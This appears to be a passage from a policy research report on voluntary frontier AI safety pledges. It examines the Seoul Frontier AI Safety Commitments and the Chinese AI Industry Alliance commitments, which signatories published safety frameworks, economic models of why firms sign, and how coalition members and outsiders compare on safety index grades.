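| Inflection AI | US | Start-up | None |
| Mistral AI | France | Model developer | None |
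| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | Research institute | None |
| Zhipu | China | Model developer | None |
| Magic (added 2025) | US | Start-up automating coding | Published before signing |
| Nvidia (added 2025) | US | Chipmaker | Published later in 2025 |
| MiniMax (added 2025) | China | Model developer | None |
| 01.AI (added 2025) | China | Model developer | None |

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) described the first sixteen signatories as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world". That description was generous, since Tech Monitor called Mistral, Naver and the Technology Innovation Institute smaller players, and Inflection had lost most of its staff to Microsoft two months before the summit.

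The news service MLex (2025) reported the four additions on 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris. The UK government has not updated its list since. There were still twenty signatories in December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

The *Seoul AI Business Pledge* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024), dated 22 May, came from the same summit as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and is easy to confuse with them. In the pledge, technology companies acknowledge their role in fostering the AI industry. Signing it did not bind a company to the Commitments.

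### What the signatories promised

The text the UK government published has eight numbered paragraphs, grouped under three outcomes. The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage severe risks. Each signatory promises to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and describe how it will keep its models' risks below them. It also promises not to develop or deploy a model if it can't keep the risks below those thresholds.

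The second outcome is accountability, which means giving people inside the company the responsibility and resources to keep these promises. The third is transparency. Signatories should tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments and what part outsiders, such as governments and academics, play in checking them.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer assessed a model during training or gave its safety team enough staff, because most of this work happens inside the company. Reviewers with inside access would also have trouble, because compliance with such commitments can be hard to measure and open to interpretation, as *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out.

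The only commitment with a deadline and a visible result is to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Even this leaves signatories much discretion, because each sets its own thresholds and can withhold details if publishing them would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information.

The commitments also apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Most of the sixteen signatories probably had no such model in May 2024. Samsung, for example, was not selling one, so its framework would have covered only models it might build later. A firm in that position could argue that it owed no framework, although the governments announced that every signatory would publish one.

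### The developers that never signed

Alibaba and DeepSeek have not signed the Seoul commitments, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a review of nine leading developers by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. Apple, Baidu, ByteDance, Moonshot and Tencent are also missing from the official list of signatories.

It is not publicly known whether the hosts asked Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek to sign. The British technology ministry did not respond when MLex asked for comment on the February 2025 additions. Alibaba and Tencent must have known about the pledge, since both attended the first AI summit in Britain in November 2023 and both had invested in MiniMax, which signed. DeepSeek was little known outside the field in May 2024, so the hosts may not have thought of it. By the time the list was updated in February 2025, DeepSeek's app had made news around the world and caused Nvidia's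 share price to fall sharply, so the hosts are much less likely to have overlooked the company then.

The absence of these companies' signatures is weaker evidence of refusal than it first appears. Leaving the pledge unsigned for two years amounts to declining it only if someone is still collecting signatures. The deadline for frameworks has passed, and a company that wanted to sign in 2026 might not have known whom to ask. Several of the Chinese firms had also signed their own industry's commitments in December 2024 and may have seen little point in signing a second set.

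### Who published a framework

In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven companies with a published framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, whose document was still a draft. Seven signatories had published nothing: Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu and 01.AI. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices.

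IBM and Samsung seem to have felt some pressure to have something to show, but not enough to write the document they had promised.

Nvidia published a framework later in 2025, and xAI replaced its draft with a final version, bringing the total to twelve of the twenty signatories by December 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counted eight signatories that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese ones. As of 3 June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, the Future of Life Institute still found no framework from Mistral or Zhipu, now called Z.ai. For the other six, METR's December count is the most recent check.

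Four of the twelve frameworks existed before their companies signed the pledge, so the pledge did not produce them. Anthropic and OpenAI had adopted theirs in 2023, Google DeepMind introduced its own a few days before the summit, and Magic published one in 2024, before it signed.

Eight firms published their first framework after signing. Three of them (Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) had a second reason to publish, because they also belonged to the Forum, which expects members to publish guidelines on risk. The other five (Cohere, G42, Naver, Nvidia and xAI) are the best evidence that the pledge changed what companies did, though they may have been responding to customers or to the prospect of regulation.

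All six Forum members have published a framework, compared with six of the other fourteen signatories. Forum members would probably have published more often even without the Forum's entry criteria, because they are among the richest signatories and the closest to the frontier.

### What the frameworks contain

METR also recorded which elements each framework contains. Three closely match the Seoul text: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. The table lists them alongside the grades the Future of Life Institute gave five of these companies for their frameworks in 2026.

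| Company | Thresholds | Can halt deployment | Can halt development | Grade in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | B− |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | C− |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | D |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | – |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | – |
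| Naver | No | Yes | No | – |
| Nvidia | No | No | Yes | – |
| Cohere | No | No | No | – |

Only six frameworks have all three elements, so fewer than a third of the twenty signatories have published what the commitments most clearly call for. METR recorded only whether an element was present, which can make a weak framework look stronger than it is. For instance, METR credits xAI with conditions for halting deployment, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a decision about deployment.

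The non-profit SaferAI did the most detailed scoring. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded all twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

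A low score does not mean that a company broke its promise, since the Seoul text requires much less than a nuclear regulator would. The scores also measure only what a company has written down, not how it behaves. Still, two of the findings are relevant to what the signatories promised. Outsiders are supposed to be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Signatories also promised to give public reasons when they changed their approach, but Stelling and colleagues found company commitments that had become weaker without a clear justification.

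The Seoul commitments explicitly require signatories to explain how they chose their thresholds. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), even Anthropic, the best-rated company, had not done so, and had described itself as "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". It shared a more specific list of worrying capabilities only with selected organisations, including the Frontier Model Forum.

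The number of companies that kept the whole promise depends on how literally one reads it. Nine days after the deadline, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the original sixteen had left at least one component unfulfilled, which implies that six had fulfilled them all. It gave six of those ten an F. METR's list also shows six original signatories without a proper framework, so these are probably the same firms. If so, the other four, including Meta and xAI, published something that fell short.

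In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text has no such exception, but it lets companies revise their approach, and they have done so. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from one dated September 2023 to version 3.4. A signatory can therefore change what its framework requires and still keep its promise to have one.

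Less is known about whether companies follow these documents. Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had put most of their policies into practice, while its entries for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI describe the work as still in progress. The institute can't verify such claims.

### Why sixteen firms signed

Four firms founded the Frontier Model Forum, and 16 signed the Seoul commitments ten months later. The lighter terms at Seoul could explain the difference, as predicted by the theory that more firms sign pledges that require little of them.

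But the governments that convened the Seoul summit also had a reason to want a long list of signatories, whereas the Forum's founders had no particular reason to want one. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, celebrated having "so many leading AI companies from so many different parts of the globe". Two of the sixteen came from South Korea, the co-host. The number of signatures may reflect whom the hosts wanted to include as much as how demanding the terms were. Comparing the Forum's four founders with Seoul's sixteen signatories is also unfair to the Forum, because most of the sixteen would have failed its capability test in 2023.

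The companies' statements suggest that they gained publicity by signing. The UK government's press release quotes a representative or adviser from thirteen of the sixteen. Meta's Nick Clegg used his quote to promote Llama 3, the company's latest open model, and the Technology Innovation Institute mentioned its commitment to open-source models. A place in a government announcement has some value for a company like G42 or Zhipu, which had far less international standing than OpenAI.

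Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was unusually frank about the company's priorities on the day it signed. He welcomed a growing focus on "the most pressing concerns", by which he meant problems like misinformation, data security and bias. Cohere later wrote a framework about malware, child sexual exploitation and discrimination, and received the lowest score of the twelve. Because it had been open about its priorities, it seems unfair to call this bad faith. Still, a pledge can collect many signatures if each company is free to decide what "severe risks" means.

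The fact that firms far from the frontier signed supports the view that companies join pledges that require little of them, because the duties hardly applied to these firms. The free-rider account can also explain why they signed, but not why eight of the twenty signatories failed to keep the part of a modest promise that anyone could check.

METR keeps a public list, so the chance of detection is close to 100%, yet these eight firms still broke their promise. Complying can't be very burdensome if Naver and G42 managed it. In the low-cost pledge model, the penalty for publishing nothing must therefore be very small.

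The pattern of failures is less damning than in that model's worked example, where the least careful firms sign and ignore the terms. Most Seoul signatories without a framework had no model near the frontier, so their broken promises probably did little harm. Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu are more worrying because they compete on capability. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, thought Zhipu's GLM-5.2 worth comparing with earlier frontier models from the United States and China.

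### Late entry and missing penalties

The British government added the February signatories on a Friday, and the frameworks were due the following Monday. Magic already had one. Nvidia took months to publish, and MiniMax and 01.AI had published nothing by the end of the year. They may have agreed to the terms before the update, or understood that the deadline did not apply to them. But companies that expected trouble over a missed deadline would probably not have let the government announce them so close to it.

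Both batches of names appeared within days of a summit, as the theory of undemanding pledges predicts for firms that sign for publicity. The theory fits less well with the fact that the British list did not grow when India hosted a summit in February 2026. Perhaps signing was no longer newsworthy by then, or perhaps no host was seeking signatures.

There is no sign that any signatory has faced consequences for failing to publish. The commitments include no penalty, and the update log on the British government's page records additions but no removals. Non-profits have done the public checking. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, uses a civil-society tracker to describe what happened after the deadline.

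Investors don't seem to have penalized Zhipu or MiniMax either, though neither had published a framework when it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Zhipu raised $558 million. MiniMax raised $619 million a day later, and its shares more than doubled, according to AFP's *Chinese AI unicorn MiniMax soars 109 percent in Hong Kong debut* (2026). Most buyers had probably never heard of the Seoul commitments, so these results aren't evidence that investors weighed the broken promise and forgave it.

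Zhipu's missing document need not mean that the company is indifferent to safety. Its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely. No corporate leader from the other eight companies in the Future of Life Institute's index signed it. Zhang's signature could reflect concern about safety, the company's tendency to sign public statements, or both.

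### A list that law can build on

Supporters of the pledge can answer that compliance in the first two years is the wrong test. If a broad group of companies accepts that a serious developer publishes a safety framework, they can argue, the practice becomes normal and legislators can later make it compulsory. The link to regulation dates from the day of the announcement, when Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, said the commitments would help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation", and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that regulation would have to accompany them.

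Later events partly support them. Three of the sixteen companies had safety frameworks when they signed, and ten had them by March 2025. California and the European Union have since included the same kind of document in their rules for large developers.

It is less clear that the number of signatories mattered. Legislators could have copied the idea from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI even if Samsung and Inflection had never signed. A broad list might help more in countries where the leading American firms have little influence, such as China, but none of the three Chinese signatories has set an example that legislators could copy.

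Signing at Seoul does not predict how a company will treat later rules. Meta published its framework and then refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Mistral ignored its Seoul promise but signed the code, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework, though not to publish one. A law backs the code in Mistral's home market, and that may have influenced the company more than its Seoul promise did.

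The reply also complicates the low-cost pledge account. A company that expected legislation to follow would have seen its signature as consequential, because it was helping to create a duty that a government could one day enforce. That prospect might have deterred a firm with no safety team but attracted Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, since a law modelled on documents they had already written would cost them less than it would cost their rivals.

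## Who signed the Chinese industry commitments

On 24 December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments of China's AI Industry Alliance. They include Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent, none of which is on the Seoul list. The economic models assume that a firm that declines to join loses only the coalition's benefits. That assumption may not hold here because, although these companies were formally as free to refuse as the Seoul signatories, the alliance has close ties to a ministry that writes rules for them.

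### The alliance and the ministry

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, is the alliance's secretariat. Yu Xiaohui heads CAICT and is also the alliance's secretary-general, according to a CAICT statement on the website Secrss (2025). GMT8 Press' *The 16th plenary meeting of the Chinese Artificial Intelligence Industry Development Alliance* (2026) reports that a ministry official set out the ministry's priorities to the alliance in February 2026.

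In 2019 and 2020, the alliance's working groups, led by CAICT officials, made recommendations and created a "self-discipline" pledge for the industry. Singer (2025) writes in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that these recommendations became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company considering the new commitments in 2024 therefore had some reason to expect that they would also lead to regulation.

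### The signatories and the absentees

The China AI Industry Alliance published the names of the first 17 signatories with the commitments. By July 2025, a website launched by CAICT and the alliance listed five more, according to the *Special Edition* (2025) from Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

| Type of company | Signed in December 2024 | Added by July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, ByteDance (through Volcano Engine), Huawei, Tencent | – |
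| Start-ups training large language models | 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu | – |
| Older AI companies | Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime | – |
| Telecoms | China Mobile, China Telecom's AI company | ZTE |
| Cybersecurity | 360 | Qi An-Xin, Sangfor |
| Phone makers | – | Honor, Vivo |

None of the five later signatories is a leading developer of general-purpose models. They extended the list to more of the technology industry, but four well-known model developers, Moonshot, StepFun, Baichuan and ModelBest, have not signed. None of the four has explained why, and it is not publicly known whether the alliance invited them.

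Indifference to severe risks does not obviously explain why some companies did not sign. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) describes a June 2024 conference at which the heads of Baichuan, Moonshot, ModelBest and Zhipu discussed safety. Baichuan's head compared artificial general intelligence to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and Moonshot's raised the possibility of a model with its own intentions. Of the four companies, only Zhipu signed the commitments six months later. In July 2025, StepFun co-founder Zhu Yibo signed a statement by scientists calling for global red lines on AI behaviour, which goes further than the alliance's commitments.

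The companies that signed differed from those that didn't more in size than in attitude. Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent all signed, but only four of the eight start-ups did. The alliance may simply have started with the companies it knew best.

### The text beside the Seoul commitments

| Subject | Chinese commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | Name a leader for safety and set up specialised teams | Give people inside the company responsibility and resources |
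| Limits on risk | Set "realistic" risk baselines | Set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain them |
| Stopping | No matching promise | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below the thresholds |
| Testing | Red-team models before releasing or updating them | Assess severe risks throughout a model's life |
| Data and infrastructure | Detect poisoned training data, encrypt operational data, test systems for weaknesses, plan for incidents | Less detailed |
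| Open models | Take appropriate safety measures | No specific clause |
| Transparency | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Publish a safety framework and explain how outsiders can check it |
| Research | Study the risks of AI agents and robots, and share findings | Study the risks of frontier models |
| Deadline | None | February 2025 for the framework |

Singer found that some of the wording in the Seoul and Chinese commitments was identical, and concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese ones directly. A company could meet both sets of commitments on teams, red-teaming, disclosure and research with much the same work, but the Chinese commitments are more demanding on data and infrastructure.

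The largest gap is that no signatory promises to hold back a dangerous model. Signatories promise to set risk baselines, but the Chinese wording asks only for baselines that fit a company's actual needs. They don't have to publish these baselines or say what they will do if a model crosses one. A company could arguably keep all six promises even if it found a serious danger in testing, took some steps to reduce it, described the remaining risk in its documentation and released the model anyway.

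The testing clause also emphasizes ordinary uses, giving priority to a model's reasoning and its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A developer could test carefully for bad medical advice without checking whether its model helps someone make a pathogen.

Singer suggests that the government found red lines too restrictive because it wanted AI to boost the economy and wanted people to forget its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The range of signatories may be another reason. A threshold for help with biological weapons would have little relevance to China Mobile, and the alliance wanted one text that 17 quite different companies could sign.

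### Follow-up and the dispute over a second round

The original commitments had no timetable, but according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), CAICT soon asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety evaluations. It referred them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks and encouraged them to share their own methods of evaluating risk. By contrast, follow-up on the Seoul commitments was left mostly to non-profits.

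The results appeared on the new website in July 2025 as short summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI judged them fairly generic and found little detail on individual companies. They don't show whether a particular company, such as DeepSeek or Huawei, follows a given practice. CAICT may well know more than it published, since it has also kept companies anonymous when releasing results from its safety tests. If so, CAICT might notice if a company ignored its promises, but the public would be unlikely to find out.

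On 26 July 2025, CAICT and three other institutions released the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. They released it in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The first five commitments were unchanged from the earlier version. The sixth no longer mentioned agents and robots, and it now included a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in high-risk settings. A new seventh commitment covered international exchange and public education.

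Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, called this a second round of commitments and noted that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. A reader objected in a comment beneath the article that the new text was only a plan for the alliance's future work, so companies had not signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they carried out the first commitments.

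The new text consists of seven promises in the same form as the original six, with a preamble that adopts them as a code of conduct. It assigns no tasks or dates, so the reader seems to be wrong about what kind of text it is. The objection about signatures is stronger. CAICT's statement names no company that signed the new text, and the network that launched it had no companies among its founding members. Concordia AI describes the five newcomers as joining the original 17, which would mean DeepSeek is still on the list.

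The Framework is probably best described as a revised pledge to which the alliance carried over the old signatures. If so, DeepSeek neither renewed its promise nor withdrew it. A departure by DeepSeek, China's best-known developer, would matter for the theories because it would be the clearest sign of internal instability in any of the three coalitions, but the evidence is too thin to conclude that it left.

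### Developments in 2026

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a separate set of commitments, led by the alliance, on agent safety, a topic that had been dropped from the revised text. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reported the signing but did not name the companies. Four fewer companies signed than in 2024, but without the names it is impossible to tell whether some refused or the alliance asked a different group.

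CAICT also added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous domains to the second version of its AI Safety Benchmark, released on 10 February 2026, although the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of this. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), companies could register their models for assessment in June and July, and CAICT would then issue certificates and publicise the results. Companies benefit from having a certificate to show customers, but nothing suggests that CAICT reserves certificates for signatories.

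In April the ministry and nine other bodies issued measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees to review projects, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). This duty is close to the first commitment, although an ethics committee is not the same as a safety team, and it applies equally to Moonshot and Alibaba. As more of the pledge becomes law, a firm gains less by not signing.

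### The overlap with Seoul

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first Seoul signatories, and it signed the alliance's commitments in December 2024. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Chinese commitments first, and the British government added them to the Seoul list less than seven weeks later. All three Chinese companies on the Seoul list are therefore also on the Chinese list, but 14 of the 17 original Chinese signatories never joined the Seoul list.

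All three are start-ups, which may value a place on an international list more than Alibaba or Tencent do.

At least some Chinese companies had a chance to sign at Seoul and did not take it. Singer reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit. He doesn't say which ones, so any particular firm could be absent because it wasn't invited. Still, his report counts against the explanation that the two lists share few names mainly because political barriers between countries divided the developers into separate coalitions. Such barriers should have left Chinese companies little chance to sign.

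American trade restrictions don't seem to be enough of an obstacle either. The US Entity List, which has included Huawei since 2019, prohibits trade and technology transfers with the organisations on it. Elmgren and colleagues point out that it doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, though they expect a listing to discourage it. Signing a public pledge doesn't transfer any technology. Export controls can help explain why Chinese developers are absent from the Frontier Model Forum, but they explain much less about which of them signed the Seoul commitments.

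### Convergence on the same norms

Singer sees the two lists as steps towards a common standard. He argues that Chinese officials often launch a domestic version of an international idea before accepting the international one, because a policy with Chinese roots has more legitimacy at home. China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before it signed the declaration at the first AI summit, held in Britain. On this view, the alliance's commitments prepared Chinese companies to sign the Seoul commitments.

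In January 2025, Singer hoped more of them would do so around the Paris summit the next month. Of the 16 that could have, two did, which is a weak result for the theory even if nobody was collecting signatures after Paris.

The commitments' text and the related tests are better evidence that Chinese and American approaches are converging than the list of signatories is. CAICT used American safety frameworks as models, the 2025 revision gave more weight to misuse and international exchange, and the 2026 benchmark covers several of the dangers that American developers test for. But the revised commitments still set no point at which a company must stop. The closest Chinese equivalent to a Seoul framework is one that Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution that signed neither list, published with Concordia AI in July 2025. It includes red lines and early warning indicators for risks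 such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication. Chinese and American institutions may be coming to agree on which dangers to test for without Chinese companies promising to act on the results.

### Whether companies could refuse

The Chinese state has a good deal of power over developers. Anyone who offers a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public must register it. Regulators test the model before release, and both provincial and national offices must approve it. Regulators had registered 302 systems by the end of 2024, according to Concordia AI. A company that depends on these approvals might hesitate to refuse a request from a state institute, even if nobody threatened it.

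The regulator also uses its powers. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) lists five signatories, Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek, in connection with a campaign whose first results came out on 6 July 2026. According to a fuller extract of the notice reproduced by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree (2026), officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents for faults that included failing to register models.

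The notice praises the five companies for taking their responsibilities seriously, so this was not a punishment. Huawei, for example, had begun checking whether AI services in its app store were registered, and MiniMax was blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software. The campaign shows that the state can make large developers change their products, but it was unrelated to the alliance's pledge.

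CAICT itself can't withhold a licence, because the Cyberspace Administration runs the registration system and CAICT is a research institute under a different ministry. Its influence comes from writing standards, testing models and advising officials. No company has publicly complained of pressure to sign, and there is no report that Moonshot, StepFun, Baichuan or ModelBest suffered for staying out. All the evidence for pressure is about what the state could do to a company that refused.

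### What the models predict when refusal is costly

The low-cost pledge model compares a firm's gain from signing, R, with the cost of complying, C, or the expected penalty for a breach, dP, whichever is smaller. Now let S be what the firm expects to lose if it refuses the convenor, perhaps through slower approvals or less of a say in new standards. It signs when

R + S > min(C, dP)

Whether it then complies still depends only on C and dP. The table applies this to the earlier ten-firm example, with R at 4.5, a 60% chance of detection and a penalty of 10.

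| Loss from refusing | Cost of complying | Firms that sign | Firms that comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | As before | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | Doubled | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | As before | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | Doubled | 10 | 3 |

Once firms lose 2 by refusing to sign, all ten sign even if the burden of complying doubles, so readers can no longer tell from the number of signatories how demanding the terms are. Pressure also raises compliance here, because it brings in firms that would rather keep the promise than risk the penalty for breaking it, but compliance rises much less than the number of signatures.

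The other models' predictions fail in the same way. In the free-rider example with six firms, each member of a full coalition could gain 7.5 by leaving. A convenor that can impose a loss greater than 7.5 on any firm that leaves keeps all six, whereas the model predicts a coalition of three. In the club example, five members would rather exclude the sixth firm, but if the convenor decides who joins, they can't, and the size of the coalition depends on whom the convenor wants in it.

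The convenor's aims are therefore more likely to explain who signed. The English version of the July 2025 preamble calls self-discipline essential for gaining the trust of the international community, while the same sentence in the Chinese version mentions only the trust of society. The English text, at least, seems to have been written for foreign readers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) similarly concluded that the government backed the new safety association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. A convenor with that aim would want signatures from companies that foreigners recognise, such as Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek, and would have little reason to insist on thresholds that might slow them down.

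Companies may also have signed willingly. If they expected the pledge to become regulation, as the 2019 pledge partly did, signing could give them a say in that regulation. An expected reward for signing has the same effect in the inequality as an expected loss from refusing, so the list of signatories can't show which one led a company to sign.

The four start-ups that did not sign are the most useful evidence on whether companies were free to refuse, but only if the alliance asked them to sign. If it did, and they refused without suffering for it, the signatories could probably have refused too, or at least the start-ups among them could have. We would learn more about the pledge from a published invitation to Moonshot from late 2024 than from the whole list of signatories.

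## Whether firms outside did less on safety

A developer that stays out of a coalition may still test its models as carefully as any member. It is a free-rider only if it gains from the coalition's work, spends less on safety than a comparable member, and does so because the coalition exists.

The first condition is fairly easy to check because developers often name the tests they use. The second is harder to check because developers don't publish comparable safety budgets. Researchers instead grade what each firm discloses about its tests and policies, but these grades are only a rough guide to effort.

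The third condition is the hardest to observe because it depends on what the outsider would have done if the coalition had never existed. Suppose a Forum member runs ten safety tests on each new model and xAI runs six. The record would look the same whether xAI dropped four tests because the Forum had already published work on them or never meant to run more than six. Comparing outsiders' behaviour before and after the Forum began in July 2023 would help, but xAI and DeepSeek were both founded that month, so neither has an earlier record.

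A coalition's work can lead outsiders to do more on safety. Designing a good test of whether a model helps with virology takes experts and money, but running a published one takes much less of both. Once a coalition publishes such a test, a firm that would otherwise have skipped virology may test for it. The standard free-rider model omits this effect because it assumes the cost of safety effort is fixed.

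### Members and outsiders in the AI Safety Index

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June. Seven experts graded them in six areas covering 37 indicators, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

The four Forum members in the Future of Life Institute's index averaged 2.07, and the five firms outside the Forum averaged 0.64. Among the members, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32. Amazon and Microsoft are also members, but the index does not cover them. Among the outsiders, Z.ai (Zhipu) scored 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33. Converting the letter grades in the institute's summary to numbers shows where the two groups differ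 most.

| Area | Four Forum members | Five outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 2.05 | 0.14 | 1.91 |
| Governance and accountability | 2.00 | 0.14 | 1.86 |
| Safety frameworks | 2.18 | 0.48 | 1.70 |
| Information sharing | 2.50 | 0.88 | 1.62 |
| Current harms | 1.85 | 0.82 | 1.03 |
| Existential safety | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

The gap is smallest in existential safety, but only because no company scored above a D+. It is next smallest in current harms, where grades depend more on benchmark results and reported incidents, and less on what companies write about themselves, than they do in other areas. Z.ai and Alibaba each earned a C− for current harms, while Meta earned a D−. Some of the outsiders' low grades in other areas therefore probably reflect how little they publish, and they may do more than they disclose.

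The index also rewards companies for taking part in surveys and coalitions. All four members answered the institute's survey, but only one of the five outsiders, Z.ai, did. The experts saw the answers before grading. Signing the Seoul commitments is one of the indicators, so a company can raise its grade slightly by joining a coalition, whatever it does afterwards.

Three of the five outsiders are Chinese, and the Future of Life Institute warns that comparing them fairly with American companies is difficult, because voluntary commitments are common in the United States while Chinese firms are guided more by draft laws and official standards. Asked about its last place, Mistral said the index did not suit its way of developing models, according to an AFP report in NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. That leaves xAI as the only outsider working under much the same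 conditions as the members.

### The White House commitments

The White House collected an earlier set of promises from American and other Western companies, and a study of those promises covers more firms than the index does. The signatories made eight commitments: they would test their models for dangers, share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward people who report flaws. They would also label AI-generated sound and images, report what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer detection.

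Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on them, using what each company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

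| Signed | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Adobe 50%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37%, Scale AI 37%, Stability AI 37% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13.3% |

(The paper prints 37% for Adobe, but its averages only work if Adobe scored 50%.)

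Companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher on average than later signatories, but this may be due to Forum membership rather than the date of signing. Six of the seven July signatories are the Forum's six current members, and they have the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored below the average for the September group. That is weak evidence because it is only one company, and one that had lost most of its staff in early 2024. Forum members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

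A small part of this gap, about three of the 34 points, comes from an indicator that credits companies for belonging to a body that shares information about risks. Wang and colleagues gave seven companies this credit, mostly because they belonged to the Forum.

A larger problem is that the commitments were a poor fit for some signatories. A company that makes no images or audio got full marks on the commitment to label them, while a company that hardly develops models could lose marks for not protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting weights. Some of these may have had good security without disclosing it, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting.

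### xAI, Nvidia, Apple and DeepSeek

xAI offers the clearest evidence that an outsider benefits from the Forum's work. The model card for Grok 4.1, from November 2025, reports results on VCT, which appears to be the 322-question virology test that the Forum's AI Safety Fund supported. xAI used only the text questions. It could also use the Frontier Model Forum's method for rating jailbreaks, which should help a company decide which ones to fix first.

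xAI also discloses much less than the closest member, Meta. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI's card covers biological, chemical and cyber risks in two pages, assigns the model no risk level, and includes no results on whether it can automate AI research. Meta's report on its Muse Spark model spends 19 pages on chemical and biological risks and another 16 on cyber risks. xAI has published some of its system prompts, the standing instructions it gives its models, which Meta has not. But the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

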